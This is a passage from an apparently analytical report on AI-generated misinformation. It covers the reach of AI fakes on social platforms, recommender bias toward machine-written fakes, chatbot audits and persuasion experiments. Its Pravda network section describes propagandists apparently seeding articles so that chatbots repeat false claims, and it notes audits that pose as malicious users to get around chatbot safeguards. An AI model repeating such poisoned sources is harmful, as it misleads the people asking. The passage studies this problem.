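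All such figures depend on what fact-checkers choose to check. Full Fact's staff look through the media, social media and the record of Parliament each morning, but they can check only some of the claims they find. If falsehoods doubled overnight, the number of checks would stay the same, though the mix might change. The mix also changes with the news. During the 2024 British election campaign, politicians' own claims took up much of the fact-checkers' time, and Full Fact's editor saw "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction, according to Press Gazette's *Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*. Once a campaign ends, AI pictures can take up a larger share of the checks without becoming more common. Full Fact has also checked online posts as part of Meta's fact-checking programme, and it would probably check fewer with less support of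 that kind.

A picture of an event that never happened is easier to refute than a true statistic in a misleading context. Yet Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's finding that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. AI-written text is harder to recognise than an AI picture, so these counts probably understate AI's part in false articles. Collecting more examples doesn't remove selection bias, and Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which analyses 112 items, calls its dataset a snapshot.

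### A random sample from six platforms

Random sampling avoids most of these problems, because the researchers don't choose which posts to examine. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, by the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, reports the results of such a sample from October 2025. Science Feedback and its partners drew posts on matters of public interest from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Professional fact-checkers judged the posts, and more widely seen posts counted for more in the results. For the first time, the fact-checkers also recorded whether misleading posts contained AI-generated images or video.

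| Platform | Misinformation among sampled posts | AI content among misinformation posts | Both together, as a share of sampled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1.1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the product of the other two and is only approximate, since they may be weighted differently. It covers only posts on the topics Science Feedback chose. Health accounted for about 43% of all the misinformation, the war in Ukraine for 23% and national politics for 12%. Health made up 57% of the AI-generated posts on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, and a growing number of them featured invented doctors or imitations of real ones.

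By late 2025, AI was already a substantial source of misinformation on the two video platforms, though at least three quarters of misleading posts there contained no AI images or video. Facebook's 7% is well above the figure of under 1% that Meta gave for its platforms during the 2024 elections. That suggests growth, but Meta was counting fact-checked election content, while Science Feedback's sample was mostly about other topics. Science Feedback's measure also leaves out AI-written text, even when a person reads it on camera, so the table provides little information about machine-written articles.

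Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and reports no labels on the other platforms. These figures are probably each platform's labelled posts as a share of all the AI posts, since they add up to about 16.5%. They can't be the share of its own posts that each platform labelled, because the overall rate can't be higher than every platform's rate. Most of the labels were therefore probably on TikTok, but TikTok also had a large share of the AI posts, so the figures don't show which platform labelled most consistently.

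### Who makes it

Many producers want advertising income and care little whether their stories are true. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-written material. An old news site has an established name and incoming links, which a new one lacks. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company halted publication in September 2026 after an investigation by the magazine Futurism. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, put monthly ad requests from pages of low-quality AI content at 184 million in January 2026 and 834 million in September. A page typically sends such a request each time a person or a program loads it, so the increase reflects visits as well as new pages. Science Feedback estimates that 81% of the low-credibility YouTube channels eligible for advertising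 income were receiving it.

People seeking clicks can spread political falsehoods with no obvious political aim. Full Fact investigated Facebook pages that posted AI pictures of British politicians with invented stories about their kindness, for example to animals. The stories were all flattering, which would be odd in an attack campaign but makes sense if the posters wanted likes and shares. Some commenters believed them, and one predicted that they would win the politician votes. Meta removed some of the most prolific accounts after the investigation.

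Governments pay for false content rather than earn money from it. DC Weekly, the Iranian operation with the invented journalists and the Pravda network all seem to be government-funded. A state-backed site can be hard to distinguish from one run for advertising revenue, because both need a steady supply of ordinary news, and NewsGuard's list includes both.

Partisans also imitate newspapers. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race for the US House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified, and Huo could not find out who runs them. The sites deceive readers mainly by posing as local news, because even an accurate article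 about a candidate's record can mislead readers about who published it. A language model makes a bigger difference when someone has to fill 37 sites than when they need only 16 stories, which one person could write without much trouble.

Jokes are a smaller source. Before the 2024 British election, somebody posted a video in which the broadcaster David Dimbleby appeared to announce that the Conservatives had won no seats. It combined real footage from 2015 with a fake voice. Fact-checkers at the PA news agency thought it was probably satire, because the election hadn't happened yet, but Press Gazette notes that it could have confused people on election day. The story about Netanyahu's psychiatrist also began as a joke.

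Outsiders often have to guess why people make AI-generated misinformation. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that attract large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-leaning states. Such stories could serve a partisan, a foreign government or someone who only wants advertising money.

*Generative Propaganda*, the 2025 paper on influencers and political consultants, draws on interviews in Taiwan and India with people who create political content and people who work to counter propaganda. It reports that creators used AI more for efficiency than for deceiving people with deepfakes. Creators have some reason to describe their own work this way, but the people countering propaganda don't. If this account is right, counts of fake images and videos miss much of what AI contributes, because text that a model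 helped draft or translate faster looks like any other text.

Motives also affect how much more producers publish when writing gets cheaper. An advertising site profits from every extra article that earns more than it costs, so lower costs lead directly to more articles. A government or a campaign wants a particular effect, and may spend the saving on better accounts or wider distribution instead. Output is therefore likely to grow fastest among producers who publish for advertising revenue and have little interest in what readers believe.

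### Whether the total has grown

The supply of AI-written text has clearly grown. The supply of AI-generated misinformation almost certainly has too, since NewsGuard and fact-checkers in two countries all report large increases, and the different flaws in their methods are unlikely to explain them all. But total misinformation may not have grown, because AI content can replace falsehoods that people would otherwise have made by hand.

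AI's share of false posts can rise whether or not the total number does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there used to be 100 false posts a day, 5 of them AI-generated, and that AI's share has since risen to 25%. If producers have only changed tools, there are still 100 posts, 75 of them handmade. If there are still 95 handmade posts, the total has risen to about 127. If handmade posts have increased to 150, the total has doubled to 200.

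Science Feedback's two waves of measurement come closer to measuring the total amount of misinformation. Between the first wave and the second, misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% of sampled posts on TikTok, and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. Without AI-generated posts, TikTok's second figure would be about 19 points, so AI could account for the whole increase there if the first wave contained very little of it. On YouTube, AI posts could account for at most 2.3 points of the 3.5-point increase. But Science Feedback did not record AI content in the first wave, and two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the increase is a trend or reflects a change in the news. The share of posts also doesn't measure volume, since it would stay the same if true and false posts both doubled.

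Researchers could measure the change directly for articles, because Common Crawl still has the old pages. Fact-checkers could judge random pages from 2019 and 2026 by the same rules. If 1% of pages were false in 2019 and 1.3% in 2026, they would need to judge about 20,000 pages from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Judging a page takes less work than publishing a fact check, but 40,000 pages is more than fifty times the number of pieces Full Fact published in 2025.

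## How far it spreads

The best evidence on how AI-generated misinformation spreads is about pictures and videos on social media, where many platforms display view counts. Site owners on the open web mostly keep theirs private, so the evidence on machine-written articles consists of cases, indirect measures, and tests of news recommenders and chatbots, two automated systems that can pass articles on.

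### Misleading posts on X

The largest study, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), relies on Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes on misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The study collected the 94,343 notes that met this standard between January 2023 and January 2025, which covered 82,076 posts. A language model, Google's Gemma 3, read each note and recorded whether it described the post as AI-generated. This method identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3%, as containing AI content.

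The AI posts had 2.8 million views on average and the others 2.0 million. AI content therefore made up 7.3% of the posts but about 10% of the views. That difference could come from the accounts or the subjects, so the researchers fitted a regression of the form

ln E(*Y*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × AI + controls

where E(*Y*) is the expected number of reposts, likes or views, and AI is 1 for an AI post and 0 for any other. The controls include the post's topic, tone and type of media, the month, and the account's age, verification and number of followers. Because of the logarithm, AI content multiplies the expected number by *e* to the power *β*₁. For reposts *β*₁ is 0.148, and *e*^0.148 is 1.159, so AI posts got about 16% more reposts than comparable posts.

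The paper's first version used 91,452 posts, put AI's share at about 5% and came to somewhat different results:

| AI posts compared with others | Before controls | After controls | After controls, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +17% | +16% | +11% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% | +34% |
| Views | +40% | +12% | +10% |

AI posts did better on all three measures in both versions, but the estimate for likes fell by almost half, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

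The revision also fixed two weaknesses. The first version reported that AI posts came from smaller accounts but gave those accounts a higher average number of followers. The new averages, about 596,000 followers for AI posts and 882,000 for others, fit the claim. Human annotators in the first version also agreed with each other only fairly well. In the new check, three people compared 100 pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair more likely to be AI-generated. They agreed well with each other and matched the model's label 92% of the time. But choosing between two posts is easier than judging one alone, and small errors matter when AI posts are rare. If Gemma had wrongly labelled just 1% of the ordinary posts, about 760 of the 6,024 posts counted as AI-generated would actually be ordinary.

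A more serious problem is that the sample contains only posts that somebody noticed. For example, suppose a group of three ordinary posts and a group of three AI posts both have view counts of 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000. If users write notes on ordinary posts that pass 100,000 views, the ordinary posts in the sample average 500,000 views. If AI posts are harder to recognise and get notes only after 500,000 views, the AI posts in the sample average 800,000. AI posts would then appear to get 60% more views, even though both groups were viewed equally. The bias would run the other way if AI posts were easier to recognise, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder.

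The controls can also hide part of AI's effect. Posts with an image got 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video got 46% more. If someone uses AI to illustrate a claim they would otherwise have posted as plain text, the post gains from having a picture, but the regression attributes that gain to the picture rather than to AI. The 16% covers only the advantage of AI pictures over other pictures.

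The study provides evidence about media posts but almost none about machine-written articles. About 87% of the AI posts had an image or video attached, compared with 70% of the others, and some of the remaining AI posts linked to media elsewhere. Note-writers can point to a sixth finger or a station logo that doesn't match, but they have little to go on when a model wrote the text.

The AI posts were also not all serious attempts to mislead. About 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the other posts, and only 4% were about health, compared with 11%. (On TikTok and YouTube in late 2025, by contrast, more than half of the AI-generated misinformation that Science Feedback sampled was about health.) Gemma rated 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others as hard to believe. Its input showed that every post had been flagged as misleading, so the ratings are weak evidence of what readers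 thought. They do suggest that many of the widely seen AI posts were amusing or far-fetched.

### How small accounts reach large audiences

Small accounts can spread a post widely because X shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the recommendation system from the code X published in 2023. For each user, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user did not follow. It then predicted how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways, multiplied each prediction by a fixed weight, and added up the results. The weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

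Because the score is a sum, likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. A post with a predicted 20% chance of a like, 10% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.07, or 0.27. A second post with chances of 4%, 2% and 1.5% scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.20, or 0.24, so it ranks lower even though people are three times as likely to reply to it. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the first post would lead by 0.23 to 0.12.

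In a collection of posts about the 2024 American election, Li and Gao found that replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for posts linking to high-credibility sites that had the same total engagement. The low-credibility posts therefore gained more from the additive score. When the researchers simulated a rule that boosted a post only if it was expected to draw enough replies and quotes, the gap in exposure narrowed.

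The simulation does not separate AI content from other content, but it suggests one possible reason for the results on X, since people may be quick to like a striking picture. Drolsbach and colleagues did not report replies separately, so their data can't confirm that AI posts benefit from the scoring in this way.

### Views and harm in Britain

Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed the reach and harm of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. Together they had tens of millions of views. If the total was 50 million, for example, the average would be about 450,000 per item, though a few items usually account for most of the views in collections like this.

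The researchers first assessed whether each item gave people a substantially false understanding. They judged that 94 did (84%) and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model, developed at Westminster over four years, to assess what could follow if people believed the claim. It sorts the possible consequences into eight fields, from riots and vigilante violence to fraud, damage to health and shifts in political attitudes. Using this model, Full Fact found that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential for harm and 66 (59%) had little or none.

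Even among false AI items prominent enough to enter the dataset, most seemed unlikely to do specific harm. Of the possible consequences the researchers identified, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, 10 a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims or trans people, 8 individuals in no particular group, and 1 a specific person. These are potential effects, and the number of people actually harmed may be far smaller. The researchers open the study by stating that more people in Britain see more AI-generated misinformation than ever before. That is probably true, but a selection of 112 examples can't establish it.

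A fake can be widely seen without having a large effect. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video had hundreds of thousands of views within days, according to Gulf Today, but Connolly still won.

### Machine-written articles

Nobody has a comparable dataset for articles. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the largest figure for their reach, from a news report that one group used language models to produce 28,000 fake news items, which received 2.7 billion views. The average is about 96,000 views per item, far below the 2 million of the posts on X, but those posts had already attracted enough attention to get a note. The total is about a sixth of the views of all 6,024 AI posts in the X study. If the figure is right,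 one group can reach a very large audience with machine-written news, though the total doesn't show whether the views were spread across the 28,000 items or came from a few hits.

Advertising data is the closest measure of readership for AI content sites as a group, but Flynn and Fischer's count of ad requests from low-quality AI pages includes pages loaded by bots. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Imperva that bots generate more than half of all internet traffic. If the same were true of these pages, people would account for fewer than half of the 834 million requests in September 2026.

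The better-documented cases suggest that how far a false story spreads often depends little on the publishing site's own readership. With both the story about Netanyahu's psychiatrist and DC Weekly's story about Zelenskyy's yachts, the site provided what looked like a source, and other people spread the story to a wider audience. The Iranian operatives who tried to place invented stories in real news outlets were also trying to reach other people's audiences.

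Something similar may have happened in Britain after the murders of three girls in Southport in July 2024, when false claims about the attacker circulated before riots broke out. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* quotes a report that concluded that AI-generated misinformation, funded by advertising, "played a role in injecting divisive falsehoods into the public discourse". That wording leaves open how large the role was. People were also spreading rumours on social media independently of any website, and we cannot know what would have happened without the AI articles.

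If most of the reach comes from a few stories that large accounts pick up, extra articles can matter even when readers' attention is fixed. If, for example, each false article has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being picked up by a large account, a site that publishes 100 articles has a 2% chance that at least one is picked up, and a site that publishes 10,000 has an 86% chance. The typical article on either site still has hardly any readers. This is the most plausible way for volume alone to increase reach, but large accounts repeat only so many stories, so the chance for each article falls if everyone publishes 100 times as much. Extra volume also helps only if producers were held back by how much they could publish, which isn't the case for a propagandist who knows which story a politician would like to repeat and so needs only one article.

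### News recommenders

News apps also choose articles for people automatically, and their choices may favour machine-written text. Hu and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They started from GossipCop, a collection of fact-checked stories, many about celebrities, with records of who had shared or commented on them on Twitter. They used these records to build reading histories for 5,000 users, then trained two well-known recommendation models, LSTUR and NRMS, on those histories. Each model ranks candidate articles by how likely a user is to engage with them next, based on the articles the user has already engaged with.

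With only human-written articles, each list had 10 real and 10 fake stories. LSTUR filled 56.6% of the top five places with real news and 43.4% with fake news. The researchers express the lead of real news as

advantage = (*R* − *F*) / *F*

where *R* and *F* are the two shares, which gives 31% for LSTUR. For NRMS it was 27%. The models had no information about which stories were true, so they must have picked up something that real stories had in common.

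Hu and colleagues then had two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, write a second version of every story and added these versions to the lists. The models only paraphrased the real stories, but they wrote three kinds of fake ones: a paraphrase, a freer rewrite meant to be more convincing, and a new article based on the original's headline and main points. The table gives the advantage of real news in the top five places.

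| AI versions added to the list | LSTUR | NRMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, fakes paraphrased | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1, fakes made more convincing | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Llama 3.1, fakes written anew | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, fakes paraphrased | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, fakes made more convincing | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, fakes written anew | 23.0% | 26.3% |

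Real news's ranking lead over fake news shrank in all 12 tests, and in two of them real news ended up slightly behind. Hu and colleagues call this "truth decay". The effect mostly persisted when AI versions also replaced articles in users' reading histories. When AI versions entered the recommenders' training data, the loss grew with the amount of AI text for the two kinds of fake news that gave the AI more freedom. When the fakes were newly written, fake news eventually took more than half of the top places.

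Some of the decline in the first comparison might have appeared with any 20 extra articles. Adding the AI versions doubled the lists from 20 articles to 40, but the researchers still counted only the top five, which made the test stricter. Real news already had a smaller lead near the top of the original lists. For LSTUR, it was 37% in the top ten places and 31% in the top five. The paraphrase results support this explanation, because AI wording itself did not favour the fake stories. Real stories led fake ones by 12% to 27% among the AI paraphrases, depending on the models, but by only 2% to 11% among the human-written stories in the same lists.

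Comparing lists of the same length avoids this problem. When the fakes were rewritten to be more convincing rather than just paraphrased, real news lost another 6 to 14 percentage points. The results for the training data also come from lists of equal length. A recommender therefore seems able to favor fakes because of how a language model words them, but the effect of AI text in general is less certain. The real stories were never rewritten in the same way, and a newsroom that used AI as freely might recover some of the loss.

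Hu and colleagues explain the effect by familiarity. The recommenders read articles through an older language model, BERT, and may prefer text that this model finds predictable. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i* of the text and *N* is the number of words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and more predictable text has a lower value. Human-written real stories had lower perplexity than human-written fakes, but AI-written fakes had lower perplexity than AI-written real stories. The explanation fits the results from the training data better than the table. The newly written fakes were the most predictable, yet they did less damage in the lists than the convincing rewrites.

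In an ordinary news app, far fewer than one in two stories would be fake. If fakes made up 1% of the candidates and the recommender penalised them as much as LSTUR did at the start, they would take about 0.8% of the top places. Without the penalty, they would take 1%. That is a rise of nearly a third, but from a small base, and a tenfold increase in the number of fakes would matter much more. The simulation also leaves out moderation, publishers' reputations and readers, so it measures how stories rank, not how many people see them.

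### Chatbots and search answers

A false article that nobody visits can still reach people if a chatbot finds it and repeats its claims. NewsGuard has tested this for several years by asking the leading chatbots about false claims that are spreading online. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), it asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assume the claim is true, and as a malicious user trying to get around the model's safeguards.

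NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots, when asked about false claims in August 2025, repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, as the chatbots gained access to live web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that corrected the falsehood also rose, from 51% of all questions to 65%. Much of the increase in false answers came from chatbots no longer declining questions, since the share of false answers among the questions they did answer rose less, from 26% to 35%.

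A third of the questions probably came from a tester posing as a propagandist, so the 35% is not the rate an ordinary user would see. To take invented figures, if chatbots had failed on 10% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malicious ones, the average would also be 35%. The audits are small, too. The Decoder reports rates for individual chatbots from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's. All are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits ten claims asked in three ways and means that Claude's rate rests on three wrong answers.

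The results also depend on which claims NewsGuard picks. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes an earlier audit of 19 Russian narratives that found a rate of 31.75%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. Each audit used too few claims to establish a trend.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that left out the malicious questions. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected its premise. Across the whole test, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time.

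NPR put the same questions to four search engines, and the chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the search results did. This was despite a lenient standard for search, where a page of results passed if it had just one relevant link that did not repeat the false story. People may therefore be better off asking a chatbot than a search engine such questions. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's corrected most of the falsehoods and appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, while Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of them but appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

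Some answers were partly right, which makes a single failure rate hard to interpret. When Meta AI was asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it presented the claim as a report by the magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. The answer mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story, and NPR did not count this as a correction.

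Results are probably worse in languages other than English. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the answers repeated a false claim or gave no response. NPR asked its questions in English, but it cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

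These audits measure how chatbots answer questions about a falsehood, but its reach also depends on how many people ask. The Soufan Center puts ChatGPT's users at about 900 million a week. If one in 10,000 of them asked about a foreign propaganda story one week, and a quarter of those got a bad answer, 22,500 people would be misled or confused. That is about a hundredth of the average views of one post in the X study. The one in 10,000 is a guess, since no public data shows how often people ask. Google told NPR that such questions are rare, but only the companies can check. A chatbot's answer may also affect someone more than a glance at a post, because the person wanted to know.

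### The Pravda network

Much of the worry about chatbots centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites, according to The Decoder. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated this false story, which the network had published. Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, but then began citing its posts on the Russian social network VK.

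Researchers disagree about why chatbots use the network's articles. NewsGuard, like Schroeder and colleagues, thinks the network aims them at AI systems on purpose. The Soufan Center cites researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern who attribute the problem to data voids, where credible sources are scarce, rather than to deliberate manipulation of the models.

A data void can strongly affect the result. Suppose a chatbot reads five articles chosen at random from everything written on a subject, including 50 published by the network. The chance that all five come from the network is about 1 in 5 million if honest outlets have published 1,000 articles, but 82% if they have published only two. Real search tools favor reputable sites, but this helps less when those sites have published almost nothing on the subject.

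Most of the evidence fits this explanation. A remark by a Moldovan politician gets little coverage in English, while the shelling of a famous monastery gets a lot. After its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) noted that reliable information had often been scarcer than the false claims or had appeared later. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools were wrong more often when there were few reliable sources and many questionable ones.

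Data voids can't explain every failure, though. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims and got misinformation both before and after it had published articles about them. A correction may rank too low for the chatbot to find. NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, which suggests that bad sources can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it compares them with others.

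The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns what the network's operators intend and the other concerns when chatbots use their articles. The operators may well be trying to influence chatbots but succeeding only on subjects that others have written little about. To show that their influence goes further, researchers would have to find chatbots repeating the network's claims on subjects with plenty of good coverage.

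The data-void explanation is only partly comforting for readers, because a propagandist with a language model can be the first to write about Moldovan politics in English, or about a village election in any language, and so create the only source. Honest publishers can use the same tools to fill the gap. Wack and other researchers have found that models may answer questions on such topics much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data.

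## Whether readers believe and share it

Most evidence on whether people believe false stories comes from experiments, because view counts and chatbot audits don't measure belief. Researchers show participants false articles or headlines, then ask how accurate they seem and whether the participants would share them. They measure how persuasive a falsehood is by comparing its readers with people who read nothing on the subject, and they measure what AI adds by comparing AI-written falsehoods with human-written ones. Because human propaganda also persuades people, an AI-written article can be very persuasive compared with reading nothing, yet no more persuasive than an article written by a person.

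### The pooled evidence

A 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, looked mainly at how accurate or credible people found AI-generated material. It draws on 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. People rated AI text higher in the more recent studies than in older ones, but they had become more sceptical of AI images and video.

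In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two scientists from the panel, conclude that text is now the more immediate danger. They also write that people often find false machine-written text more credible than true information. The Council's summary does not include this finding, and the European experiment described below suggests the opposite. Valenzuela and Herasimenka do not quantify the upward trend for text. Better models may explain only part of it, because newer experiments may also differ in their topics and questions.

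Showing people corrective information before the falsehood, such as a short explanation of how AI systems generate text or a prompt to think about accuracy, was the most consistent countermeasure. It lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution and half of readers would otherwise have found a false article credible, that effect would reduce the share to between about 43% and 33%. Labels on content also lowered its credibility slightly on average, but their effect varied widely. These figures cover only false material, and if a warning lowered belief in true articles by the same amount, readers would be no better at telling the two apart.

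Most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and most of it tested fixed passages of text rather than conversations with chatbots.

### Readers in 27 countries

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in May and June 2025, roughly 1,000 in each of 27 European countries. Each person read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, with pictures. People had written two of the real items and two of the fake ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the other four. Respondents did not know which were which. They rated how real each item seemed and how likely they were to share it, both on four-point scales.

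| News items | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 57% | 34% |
| Fake | 34% | 26% |
| By GPT-4o, real and fake | 47% | 31% |
| By people, real and fake | 44% | 29% |

Whether an item was true affected belief far more than whether AI or a person wrote it. The share of readers who believed an item was 23 percentage points higher for true items than for fake ones, and 3 points higher for AI-written items than for human-written ones. Among the fake items, GPT-4o's versions scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher than the human ones, so two or three more readers in every 100 would believe them. GPT-4o's fake items still scored well below real items written by people, at about 2.2 against 2.6 on the four-point scale.

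The experiment tested GPT-4o's wording and pictures more than its ability to invent stories, because the model expanded existing headlines whose false claims came from people. Local experts then translated the English items, so people in most countries read a human translation of the model's prose, which may have removed some of the difference between the two kinds of text. The items also covered a single well-known war, so the results may not apply to other subjects, although they were similar across the 27 countries.

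### Experiments with earlier models

*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* compared the effect of reading GPT-3's articles with that of reading real propaganda, and compared both with reading nothing on the topic. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. Each respondent read articles on two topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the control.

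Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read one of GPT-3's articles and 47.4% among those who read an original article by human propagandists, so GPT-3's articles persuaded about 19 in every 100 readers and the originals about 23. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%, no longer clearly below the figure for the originals. Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers gave GPT-3 better instructions and used only the best of three articles on each topic. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best articles by their results in the survey, which a propagandist would not know in advance.

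A rise of 19 points is large for a single article, probably partly because of the choice of subjects. Few Americans have a firm view on whether Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border, and people without an opinion can easily adopt one they have just read. Some of the claims were also debatable rather than plainly false, so agreeing with them was not always a mistake. Agreement did not require much trust either, since only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy. The survey of DC Weekly's readers likewise found little difference between articles the site had copied and those it had rewritten with AI.

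Other early experiments have had conflicting results on whether AI or human falsehoods are more believable. Stefkovics and Gere cite one by Spitale and colleagues, in which people rated false posts by GPT-3 as more accurate than false posts by people. Bashardoust and colleagues compared 20 false stories about COVID-19 by GPT-4 with 20 by people, in an experiment with 988 participants in the United States. Participants found GPT-4's stories less accurate but were about equally willing to share both kinds. As Stefkovics and Gere note, many people would share a story even when they recognised it as false, so a more believable fake won't necessarily spread further.

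With GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the difference between AI and human falsehoods was small and its direction varied. The models of late 2026 may do better when compared with the same human-written texts. Only 52.4% of readers in the GPT-3 experiment thought the original propaganda was well written, so it was a fairly low standard for comparison.

### Varied wording and repeated claims

Schroeder and colleagues worry that many differently worded posts will seem to come from many independent people. Psychologists have found that repeating a claim tends to make people believe it more (the illusory truth effect) and think that more people agree with it. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, but identical posts look coordinated. In theory, rewording each post makes the coordination harder to see while keeping the benefit of repetition.

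Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) test this idea most directly in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase copied posts from two real American campaigns. One claimed that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen, and the other promoted "Plandemic", a video alleging that an elite was using the coronavirus to gain money and power. The paraphrases had a much more varied vocabulary, with a type-token ratio 44% higher on average, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%.

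The researchers then showed posts to 1,200 Americans. In one group, seven of every ten posts repeated the campaign's message in identical words. In a second group, the same share repeated it in wording varied by GPT-3.5. A control group saw other posts. On a six-point scale, people who saw the varied posts believed the exact claim 0.13 points more than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, Republicans in the control group believed these claims 1.9 points more than Democrats did. Republicans also responded more to the varied posts, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

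On the researchers' measure of perceived consensus, people who saw the varied posts rated support for the broader false story 1.7 points higher than the control group did. People who saw the copied posts rated it 1.2 points higher. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show that varied wording worked better than copying, because the 0.5-point difference between the two has a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.0.

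Copied posts made people less willing to share a post from the campaign, and varied posts had no clear effect, but the direct comparison between the two was again inconclusive. When asked whether the authors were trying to persuade them, people gave high average ratings for both kinds of post, 5.1 out of 6 for the copied ones and 5.2 for the varied ones.

Varied wording gave these falsehoods at most a small advantage with readers. The advantage could be larger for less famous claims, because repetition works best on statements that people are unsure about, and most participants already rejected these two stories. Participants who knew less about the subject showed a bigger rise in perceived consensus. Dash and colleagues also point out that repetition has more effect over days or weeks than in one sitting. For now, the clearest benefit to a propagandist is that reworded posts can get past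 filters for copied text.

### Persuasion by chatbots

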